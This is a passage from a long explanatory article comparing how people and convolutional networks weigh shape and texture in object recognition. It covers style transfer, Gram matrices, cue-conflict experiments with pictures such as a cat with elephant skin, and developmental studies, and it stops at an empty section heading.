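# Shape, texture and style in object recognition: people compared with convolutional networks

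## Shape, texture and style in images and in convolutional networks

Object recognition means naming what an image shows. People can recognise objects in photographs, and also in line drawings, paintings and silhouettes, which change or remove the object's surface. A convolutional network is an image classifier that applies the same small filters at every position of an image and combines the results over successive layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes the picture that made the difference between people and these networks widely known, a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and its three most likely answers included no kind of cat.

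Geirhos and colleagues concluded from experiments with many such pictures that these networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Other researchers dispute that description, some because they think the pictures never cleanly separated texture from shape. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a network assigns a class to an image and how a computer can give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin.

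### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three for each colour. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products. It repeats this patch by patch across the whole image, an operation called convolution. A filter with negative weights in its left column and positive weights in its right column gives a large sum wherever a dark area has a bright area to its right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. These weights come from training rather than from engineers. Training makes small corrections to them that bring the network's answers closer to the labels, which usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

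A filter's sums, laid out by position, form a feature map, or channel, which is a new picture that is bright where the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and produces one map per filter. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of maps, so they respond to combinations of features. VGG-19, the network used in much of the work on style, alternates two operations, as Gatys, Ecker and Bethge explain in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). The first is a 3×3 convolution that replaces negative sums with zero. The second is pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a map. The network has sixteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers. Each pooling layer halves the height and width of the maps, while the number of maps rises from 64 to 512 through the network, so later layers represent a greater variety of features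 but record their positions less precisely.

The readout at the end turns the last stack of maps into one score per class. ResNet-50 averages each map over all positions and computes the scores from these averages alone. The averages don't depend on where in the map the high values lie.

How much of the image can one unit respond to? A 3×3 filter in the first layer covers three pixels in width. A unit in the next layer combines three neighbouring sums and so depends on five pixels. The patch of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

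r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where k_l is the width of the filter in layer l and s_l its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. Put a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2 on top of the two layers just described, and the width goes from five pixels to six. A third 3×3 layer takes it to ten, because each step on the pooled map now spans two pixels. At the top of the network the width reaches 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50.

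The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a top unit of ResNet-50 can in principle depend on the whole object. In practice, pixels in the middle of the unit's receptive field influence it far more than those at the edge, because they have more paths to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. The architecture therefore allows a network to use outlines but does not guarantee that it does.

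There are two main hypotheses about what these networks learn. Under the older one, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, early layers find edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine the parts into a car. Methods that visualise what high-level units respond to lend this some support, because they often highlight object parts. Under the texture hypothesis, patches of fur, feather or metal anywhere in the image each add to the score of some class, and their arrangement matters little. Training allows this because it rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them. BagNet-9, a variant of ResNet-50 whose units cover at most 9×9 pixels, still places the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Local patches therefore carry enough information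 to classify much of ImageNet, although an ordinary ResNet-50 has larger receptive fields and may also use information spread over wider areas.

### What the words mean

Texture is image content that is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere in a region. Two patches from different parts of a brick wall or a cat's flank look alike even though their individual bricks or hairs don't match. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape covers the contours and parts that fit within a small patch, such as an ear or a wheel rim. The distinction between global and local shape matters because two objects can match in one and differ in the other. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangles and can be told apart only by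 their local structure.

These definitions don't separate shape from texture as cleanly as they seem to. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including the contours inside the silhouette, and texture as a region with stationary statistics. But some of their texture images are photographs of many bottles side by side. A single bottle has an outline and a neck, and its statistics are not stationary, but many bottles together meet the definition of texture at a large enough scale. Every element of this "bottle texture" is a complete object shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as "things" becoming "stuff", a phrase they take from earlier work by Gatys and his co-authors.

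Later authors define texture and shape differently. Kim and colleagues require a texture to repeat consistently within patches of various sizes, as a honeycomb or a dishcloth does, and they define shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. By this test, a shelf of bottles is not a texture in patches smaller than a bottle. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count fine surface detail and rapid local variation as texture along with repeating patterns, and they treat colour as a separate kind of information. A tiger's stripes are texture under these definitions, but the edge of a single stripe, or a cat's eye, could be classed as either texture or shape. A network that relies on such features will therefore seem "texture-biased" to one author and dependent on local shape to another.

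In this literature, "semantics" means which object an image shows, regardless of surface appearance. A photograph of a cat, an oil painting of a cat and the cat with elephant skin all have the same semantics.

Style is the surface look of an image, including its texture and colour, but it has no agreed definition in art. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) list brush strokes, the range of colours, dominant forms, the composition of a scene and even the choice of subject as candidates, and they doubt that anyone can separate style from content completely. Their example is van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, whose style nobody can reproduce without producing something that resembles the stars, which are themselves small shapes. In place of a definition, the field measures style with statistics of a network's features that don't depend on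 position.

### The Gram matrix

The measurement came out of work on texture synthesis, the task of generating new samples of a given texture. Gatys and colleagues reasoned that if a texture is stationary, a description of it should leave position out. They ran the image through VGG-19 and, for each pair of channels in a layer, multiplied the two maps position by position and added up the products:

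G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the value of channel i at position k. The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix of the layer. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes each entry as a measure of how often features i and j appear together.

Suppose two channels have the values A = (1, 0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 1) over four positions. Multiplying A by itself at each position and summing gives 2, and so does the same calculation for B. Multiplying A by B and summing gives 0, because the two features never occur in the same place. The Gram matrix therefore has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Swapping the second and third positions in both channels gives A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 1), but leaves the matrix unchanged. Applying the same reordering to both channels never changes the matrix, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Style statistics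 therefore record which features occur together, but not where they occur. If A keeps its original values and only B is rearranged, to (1, 0, 1, 0), every entry of the matrix becomes 2.

If A stands for dark and B for light, the first arrangement is a row of stripes and the second is a dark half beside a light half. These look like different textures, but a Gram matrix from this layer alone cannot separate them. A higher layer can if one of its filters responds wherever dark and light are neighbours, because that filter responds three times to the stripes and only once to the halves. For this reason, Gatys and colleagues match the Gram matrices of several layers together. When they matched only the lowest layer, the synthetic images looked much like structureless noise. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals,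 though very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. Given a photograph of an object instead of a texture, the method kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement. The intact regions grew along with the receptive fields as higher layers were added.

The independence from position is not quite complete. A yellow box in the corner of one source image repeatedly appeared near the same corner of the synthetic images. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that are active only along the image border, probably because the network pads its maps with zeros there.

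They also trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. Its top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Geirhos and colleagues count this in favour of the texture hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gram matrix discards where features occur but keeps any shape within each feature. By the formula above, a unit in that layer of VGG-19 has a theoretical receptive field 268 pixels wide, more than the whole input, so a single feature could represent a large part of an object's outline.

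### Putting one image's style on another

Style transfer combines this description of texture with a description of content. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced the method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), and their 2016 paper is its standard reference. The method keeps the weights of the VGG-19 network fixed and changes only the pixels of a new image.

The style image, say a photograph of elephant skin, goes through the network, and the program stores its Gram matrices at five layers from the bottom to the top. The content image, a cat, goes through as well, and the program stores its feature maps from one fairly high layer, positions included. A third image starts as random noise. At each round the program measures two errors: the squared difference between the noise image's feature maps and the cat's, and the squared difference between its Gram matrices and the elephant's.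 It adds them up as

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

and works out, by the same backward calculation that networks use in training, how each pixel should change to make the total smaller. After many rounds the noise has turned into an image with roughly the cat's layout and the elephant's surface.

Usually no image matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style exactly, so the ratio of α to β determines which is matched more closely. In the examples that Gatys and colleagues printed in 2016, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 left hardly anything of the photograph, while a ratio of 1 to 10 left it clearly recognisable but matched the painting less well. When the content is matched at a low layer of the network, the painting's texture seems merely blended over the photograph. At a higher layer, the photograph's edges and colours change to suit the style.

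In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) explained why a Gram matrix, which is a table of products, can capture something like style. They treated the channel values at each position as one sample, so that an image becomes an unordered collection of samples. They proved that matching two Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising a standard statistical distance between the two collections (the maximum mean discrepancy, with a second-order polynomial kernel). On their account, style transfer makes two distributions of features alike, and matching Gram matrices is one of several ways to do this.

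A much simpler statistic also serves. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, dropped the products between channels and matched only each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a content channel x and the corresponding style channel y,

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Channel A from the example has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If the same channel in the style image has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, AdaIN changes A from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 4, 2). The highs and lows stay where they were, but their level and contrast now come from the style image. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and AdaIN gives the photograph the same average. They also trained a second network, the decoder,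 on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings to turn the adjusted maps back into an image in a single pass. This is nearly a thousand times faster than the original procedure, which could take up to an hour for one image of 512×512 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues used the slow method for pictures like the cat and AdaIN to repaint all of ImageNet.

Both methods transfer more than texture in the strict sense. They also transfer colour and any contour small enough to fit within the receptive fields of the layers that supply the statistics. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat restyled with the "texture" of chairs, where local contours and pieces of silhouette appear along with the surface texture. Kim and colleagues object more generally that style transfer separates shape from texture using a network's features, with no check against what people perceive as shape or texture.

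## How people recognise drawings, silhouettes and restyled pictures

In 1988 Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju tested how well people recognise objects without their usual surface colour and texture. They flashed pictures of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds and had people name each object or check it against a name given beforehand. The pictures were either colour photographs or simple line drawings of the objects' main parts. Over five experiments, response times and error rates were almost the same for both kinds of picture. Colour gave no advantage even for objects that have a typical colour, such as a banana. Biederman and Ju concluded that people normally recognise objects from their edges.

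Adults have seen thousands of drawings, however, so they might have learned to read them as they learned to read words. Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks tested this in 1962 with a single child, who had seen hardly any pictures up to the age of 19 months and had learned words from toys and other solid objects. The child could still name familiar things in line drawings and photographs. We can't tell from one child how early or how reliably this ability develops, but the result suggests that people don't need to be taught what a drawing stands for.

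Shape also guides how children learn words. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name and asked which other objects had the same name. The children mostly picked objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. Psychologists call this tendency a shape bias, but *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) points out that network researchers use the phrase differently. In developmental psychology, it describes how a child extends a new name to things the child has never seen, while in work on networks it describes which cue decides the answer when the object belongs to a familiar category, so a strong bias of one kind doesn't prove a strong bias of the other.

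People don't need a complete outline either. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, includes pairs of drawings, each with the contour segments that the other lacks. People recognise both easily and find it hard to tell them apart. Seeing one also makes the other easier to recognise later, an effect called priming, and it does so by as much as seeing the same drawing twice would. This suggests that the visual system treats the two drawings as equivalent even though they have no line in common. A few simple forms can be enough. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* gives the examples of a circle with two dots for a face and a triangle on a square for a house.

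### Photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, compared people with a network using three pictures each of 42 kinds of object, half natural and half man-made. The first was a photograph with the background removed. The second was a professional artist's line drawing, which changed the colour and texture but kept the contours close to the photograph's. The third was a rougher sketch that also distorted the contours and the size of some parts.

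In an online experiment by Singer and colleagues, 480 participants each saw only one type of picture and typed a one-word name for each object. Synonyms counted as correct. People did almost equally well on photographs and drawings, and slightly worse on sketches. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, named 79% of the photographs correctly but only 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. Its low scores do not come from overly specific labels, because any breed of dog, for example, counted as "dog".

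The sketches alter shape as well as texture, yet people recognised most of them. People therefore cannot be matching an exact outline stored in memory. They must tolerate some change in proportions and in how the contours run. Saying only that people use shape does not explain what kind of shape description allows this.

The artist's skill matters too. In *Game of Sketches* (2018), a study of Pictionary-style guessing, people's guesses matched the sketch's label exactly in 67.27% of cases, and 83.33% counted as correct under the loosest scoring rule. People may also disagree about what a sparse sketch shows, so *SEVA* (2023), a benchmark of sketches from 128 categories at several levels of detail, records how much their answers vary and whether wrong answers are related in meaning to the right one. No model tested came close to reproducing the pattern of human answers at any level of detail.

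Convolutional networks can recognise drawings, even though VGG-16 failed on them. A network trained on sketches had already beaten people by 1.8% on a large sketch benchmark in *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015). But people recognise drawings with the same ability they use for photographs, whereas a network trained only on photographs, like VGG-16, mostly does not. Part of this difference could come from experience, since adults have seen many drawings and the network has seen few or none. The child in Hochberg and Brooks's experiment is some evidence that experience does not explain all of it.

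### Edges and silhouettes

Most direct comparisons use a task that Geirhos and colleagues designed to test people and networks on similar terms. A person sees an image for 200 or 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. The noise limits how long the visual system keeps processing the image, because the networks process it in a single pass. The person then clicks on one of 16 categories, such as airplane, bear or chair. For the networks, the experimenters combine the scores of the matching ImageNet classes, so people and networks choose from the same 16 answers and would get 6.25% right by guessing.

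The test images came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. A standard edge detector turned each photograph into something like a line drawing, and filling the outline with black produced a silhouette. The experimenters chose only photographs that four well-known networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, classified correctly. So when one of these networks fails on the edges or the silhouette, it had recognised the same object in the original photograph.

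*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) lists the accuracy of each of the ten people and of 17 networks trained on ImageNet on these images. The averages below come from those individual results. The last row covers cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, where an answer counts as correct if it matches the shape.

| Images | Ten people: average (range) | 17 networks: average (range) |
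|---|---|---|
| Edges | 87% (61–96%) | 23% (14–38%) |
| Silhouettes | 75% (64–85%) | 45% (24–56%) |
| Cue conflict, shape answers | 78% (62–86%) | 18% (12–27%) |

Even the least accurate person did better than the best network on every type of image. But people still missed a quarter of the silhouettes, although *MindSet* describes silhouettes as easy for people. The short exposure may account for some of these errors. The rest probably occurred because a silhouette blacks out everything inside the outline. A bear facing the viewer, for example, loses its eyes, muzzle and front legs.

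People also recognised edge images better than silhouettes, while the networks did worse on them. An edge image keeps the contours inside the outline, which seem to help people. The networks may do worse because thin black lines on white are less like their training photographs than a solid black region is. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a network's low score on such images could come from domain shift, the difference between training and test images, rather than from a failure to use shape.

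### Photographs in the style of paintings

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. These included sketches, which remove an object's surface, and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces it by giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. Seven people classified the sketches and five classified the Stylized-ImageNet photographs, with each person seeing 800 images from the set. The models included 24 ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, several vision transformers (which relate patches across the whole image), and models trained on up to 940 million images.

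People were more accurate than the models on sketches, edges and silhouettes, but the best models were more accurate than people on the restyled photographs. The result on restyled photographs limits the claim that people can recognise objects despite changes of style. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the background along with the object, and at full strength the repainting can break up or distort the contours that people would use. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with a longer look, but they limited viewing time to keep the comparison with single-pass networks fair.

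Equal accuracy would not mean that people and models recognise the images in the same way, so the experimenters also checked whether both made errors on the same images. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will sometimes be right together or wrong together by chance, at a rate of

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the rate at which this actually happens, their error consistency is

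κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two people who each recognise 75% of silhouettes would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of them by chance. If they do so on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they make errors on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that people agreed with one another well beyond chance, whereas κ between people and standard networks was close to zero on edge and cue-conflict images. The larger 2021 comparison had more mixed results. On the five image sets where people were ahead, including sketches, edges and silhouettes, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, which include the restyled photographs, they did not. That result combines restyling with changes such as noise, rotation and low contrast, so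 it is only indirect evidence about style. It does suggest that models did not overtake people on these images simply by getting better at what people do.

People also had trouble with some cue-conflict images. They named the shape in only 78% of trials, although their shape-bias score was 95.9%. The score is higher because it excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. The two figures imply that about one trial in five produced such an answer. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of these images seemed hard for both people and networks because a program had combined objects and textures at random. The cat with elephant skin is one of the clearer images.

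### Children from four to fifteen

Huber and colleagues adapted the 16-category task for children to test whether people acquire this reliance on shape gradually, through years of looking at pictures. In the cue-conflict part of the study, 52 children aged 4 to 15 and three adults saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. The set contained 240 cue-conflict images, mixed with 160 ordinary photographs to keep the task intuitive. The experimenters explained the strange pictures by telling the children that someone had left the pictures in the sun and they had stuck together. Children could stop after any block of 20 pictures, and the youngest group completed about 62 trials each on average.

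Even the youngest children had shape-bias scores much closer to those of adults than to those of any of the networks. The score was 88% for ages 4 to 6, 91% for ages 7 to 9, 94% for ages 10 to 12, 93% for ages 13 to 15 and 97% for adults. VGG-19 scored 8%. ResNeXt, a later convolutional network also trained on ImageNet, scored 26%, and the highest score among three models with much larger training sets was 57%. Huber and colleagues see no sign that children change strategy as they grow up. Scores rose nine points from the youngest group to the adults, but there were only three adults, too few to show whether that rise is real.

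Young children made more errors overall, mainly in particular categories. On undistorted greyscale photographs in the other parts of the study, 4- to 6-year-olds recognised 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes and cars. This suggests that they had not yet learned some categories, rather than that they saw objects differently.

The amount of visual experience is unlikely to explain the difference between children and networks. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen between 11 million and 85 million images, depending on whether a new image is counted about every eight seconds or about every second. ResNeXt was trained on 115 million images, counting repetitions. Unlike a collection of photographs, a child's images form a continuous stream, show the same few objects repeatedly from changing viewpoints, and come with touch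 and sound. The comparison doesn't show whether this kind of experience, or something children have from birth, produces their reliance on shape.

### What people get from texture, colour and shading

People can also recognise objects from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues showed people 48 texture images, three for each category, such as patches of animal fur, and almost all were classified correctly. The bottle textures contain whole shapes, but people also recognised patches of elephant skin that don't show an elephant's outline.

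Texture may matter most in the first moments of seeing. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) reviews a disagreement about this. Some researchers give texture the primary role in "ultrarapid" recognition, the fastest judgements people can make about what a picture shows. Others agree that the brain processes texture early, but argue that it does so to separate the object's shape from the background. The experiments with 16 categories can't show which view is right, because participants had time to consider their answer after the picture disappeared. Biederman and Ju's short exposures can't either, because people can keep processing a picture after it disappears. Brain recordings in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* offer some evidence against the idea that texture generally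 makes recognition faster, since information about an object's category emerged about as fast for drawings as for colour photographs.

In the 16-category task, people recognised greyscale photographs about as well as coloured ones, perhaps because categories such as bicycle and bottle are easy to tell apart by shape. This result doesn't show how much people use colour when shapes are similar, as with a lemon and a lime.

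Cutler and colleagues rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 directions each and covered them with textures from other categories, so that an elephant might have the surface of a butterfly. One version of the pictures kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on one another. The other was a flat silhouette filled with the texture. In an experiment, 131 students could look at each picture for as long as they liked. Shading and shadows helped them mainly when the object faced away and its most recognisable features were hidden. The networks gained most from them on the easier, typical views.

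Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. That is plausible, though people may also have had little room to improve on the typical views. Either way, a flat silhouette removes shape information inside the outline as well as texture, so errors on silhouettes do not measure how much people depend on texture.

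### Why accuracy does not reveal the weight of a cue

If a person can recognise a line drawing, shape is sufficient for that object and that task. The person may still use texture when it is present, so recognising the drawing does not show how heavily they rely on shape when both are available.

In the tests with 16 categories, people who saw a shape and a texture from different objects named the shape far more often. Yet the same people classified nearly all the texture images correctly and only three quarters of the silhouettes. Those accuracies alone would wrongly suggest that texture matters more to people than shape. They aren't strictly comparable, because the experimenters chose texture images that the four networks could classify but didn't filter the silhouettes in this way. But even perfectly matched tests would measure only what people can do with each cue in isolation, so measuring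 how much weight people give each cue requires images that contain both.

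## Experiments that set an object's shape against another object's texture

To test whether shape or texture decides an observer's answer, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape from a photograph of one object with the texture from a picture of another. An observer who calls a cat with elephant skin a cat is relying on its shape, and one who calls it an elephant is relying on its texture.

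One practical reason for using restyled pictures was that domain shift could explain the networks' errors on edge images and silhouettes. A restyled picture has colour and fine detail everywhere, as a photograph does. Errors on restyled pictures are also more informative. A network that fails on a line drawing of a cat may give almost any answer, but a network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin has evidently responded to the skin.

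### Making and showing the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used the same 160 object photographs as in their tests with edges and silhouettes, and their 48 texture images. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had classified all of these images correctly. Otherwise, a network might have failed to name the texture of a restyled picture because it couldn't recognise that texture even in the original image.

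Pairing every object with every texture would have produced 7,680 pictures. The experimenters made 1,280, few enough for one person to see in a single session, with five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of the pictures, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. The experimenters excluded these from the analysis because they contain no conflict, leaving 1,200.

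Ten people saw the whole set in the timed task with 16 categories. After each picture and the visual noise, they had 1.5 seconds to click on an icon. The picture lasted 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text and 200 according to its appendix, but only 200 fits the stated length of 2.2 seconds per trial. The participants had practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer, and had seen one example of a restyled picture. They were told to click on the category they saw, and that no answer was right or wrong.

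Geirhos and colleagues summarise the answers in a single number, the shape-bias score:

shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A click on "bear" for the cat with elephant skin, which matches neither class, therefore has no effect on the score.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the cases where they chose either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks chose the texture more often, AlexNet by a fairly small margin. A much deeper network (ResNet-152), a wider one (DenseNet-121) and a heavily compressed one (SqueezeNet) also chose the texture more often, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The result is therefore not limited to one architecture or to ImageNet.

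The instructions might have favoured shape, because they asked people to name an object, and elephant skin is not an object. To check this, the experimenters showed the same pictures to two more groups of ten people. One group had to ignore the textures and name the shapes, and gave almost the same answers as the original group. The other had to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to disregard. The claim about difficulty assumes that people could recognise the textures in these pictures, which later work gives reason to doubt.

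### Texture inside an outline

A simpler way to create a conflict is to cut a texture to the outline of an object and leave the rest of the picture white. Geirhos and colleagues ran this as a control experiment with 32 people, rotating their 48 textures to ten angles for variety. People again leaned towards the shape, and the networks leaned less strongly towards the texture than they had on the restyled pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found these results much harder to interpret because they thought the filled silhouettes separated shape from texture less clearly than style transfer did.

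In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, with the textures of other objects. The pictures include a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an airplane covered in otter fur. They tested VGG-19, which could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its top answer matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. This gives a shape-bias score of 56%, but the score counts only the nine pictures where the answer matched the shape or the texture.

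VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of the 40 pictures, and the reverse was true in the other 17. That split is fairly even, but the results differed much more between man-made objects and animals. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals, and its average probability was 17.9% for man-made objects and 1.75% for animals.

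Baker and colleagues offer three explanations. Sofas come in many fabrics while leopards all have similar fur, so a network may learn to give texture less weight for man-made objects. Animals also change their outline when they move, which makes it a less reliable guide to what they are. Or the network may use only local pieces of contour, which could identify many tools and instruments but are similar across four-legged animals. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

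*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later article by some of the same researchers, describes the networks as classifying by texture when shape and texture conflicted. The original counts support only a weaker claim, because VGG-19 usually recognised neither the shape nor the texture. On average, it ranked the shape's class 209th out of 1,000. For the airplane with an otter's texture, its three most likely classes were hatchet, nail and hook. Baker and colleagues report that people readily name all 40 shapes, but they checked this only in pilot studies.

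Cutler and colleagues used computer models to make far more pictures, 120,000 with shading and 120,000 as flat silhouettes. They tested three versions of ResNet-50, two of which had extra training meant to reduce texture bias. They also tested a vision transformer and Swin, a transformer that relates patches only within small windows. Each network's answer was the category, out of ten, with the highest total probability.

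On the flat silhouettes, the networks named the shape in 35% of pictures on average and the texture in 27%. With shading, the averages were 46% and 19%. Every network except Swin named the shape more often than the texture even without shading. The ordinary ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, had a shape-bias score of 56% on the flat pictures and 69% on the shaded ones, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 on the restyled pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. The two studies also used different categories and textures, but a difference this large suggests that the score depends heavily on how the pictures are made.

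### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours the texture. A convolutional network combines evidence from all positions, so every patch of background adds to the evidence for "elephant", while only part of the picture provides evidence for "cat".

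Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this by changing the pictures rather than the network. Using an ordinary ResNet-50 and the restyled images of Geirhos and colleagues, they covered the background with white and then made the object smaller. They report the shape-bias score and the percentage of pictures for which ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture. Multiplying the two gives the percentage of all pictures for which it named the shape, and subtracting that from the second figure gives the percentage for texture.

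| Version of the restyled pictures | Shape-bias score | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Making the background white changed the network's choices from a large majority for texture to a majority for shape. When Wolff and Wolff gradually restored the background texture, the network chose texture proportionally more often. Shrinking the object also shifts choices toward shape, because halving its height and width halves the length of its contours but leaves only a quarter of its textured area.

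Wolff and Wolff found the same dependence on area in artificial pictures. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images that each combined two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured discs. They tested it on images in which the two features belonged to different classes. The network tended to choose the class of the feature that covered more pixels. Its preferences reversed when they made the large features small and the small ones large, and it had no strong preference for shape, texture or colour when the features were the same size. It also relied less on a feature that varied more between training images or was missing from some of them. They therefore doubt that convolutional networks have any general preference for texture. Their experiment supports this for features they had carefully balanced in training, but it does not show what a network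 learns from ImageNet, where nobody has balanced the textures against the shapes.

However, the background does not explain why people and networks differ. Geirhos and colleagues showed people the same pictures as the networks, with texture all over the background, and when people named one of the two cues, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. They evidently discounted the background in a way that the networks did not. Wolff and Wolff tested no people, so their results don't show how large the difference would be on the masked pictures.

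A white background alone doesn't produce a majority for shape, since VGG-19 still leaned slightly towards texture on the filled silhouettes of Baker and colleagues. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to the silhouettes' lack of inner contours, such as a cat's eyes or a car's windows, traces of which remain in a masked restyled picture. This is plausible for those pictures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the flat silhouettes of Cutler and colleagues also lack inner contours and most of their networks favoured the shape.

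Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, also faded out the background, but they replaced the naming task with one modelled on the experiments in which children extend a new word to other objects. Each trial used three pictures. One was the anchor, for instance a cat with elephant texture. Another had the same shape as the anchor and a different texture, and a third had the same texture and a different shape. For each picture, the experimenters took the list of feature values that the network computes just before its readout. They then measured how similar two such lists, a and b, were by the cosine of the angle between them:

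cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A trial counted as a shape choice if the anchor was more similar to the picture with the same shape, and as a texture choice otherwise. Every trial therefore counted toward the score.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet made the shape choice in only 2% of trials when the background was fully textured, and in slightly more than half when it was white. On white backgrounds, vision transformers made the shape choice in between 70% and 80% of trials, as did a convolutional network trained on video from a camera on a child's head. When Tartaglini and colleagues used the original naming procedure, the models trained on labelled images followed a very similar pattern, so the effect of the background does not depend on the new task.

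The level of the scores is harder to interpret, because a ResNet-50 with random weights, which can't recognise anything, also strongly preferred the shape match. A preference for shape in this test is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to recognise objects by shape. The anchor and its shape match always came from the same source photograph, so they had the same contours in the same place. To rule out simple overlap, Tartaglini and colleagues moved the three objects to random positions, and all the models still chose the shape match more often than not. Better evidence of such learning comes from their final experiment, with unfamiliar shapes and textures, where the preference for shape was weaker overall but stronger in trained models than in untrained ones.

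### What people could see in the pictures

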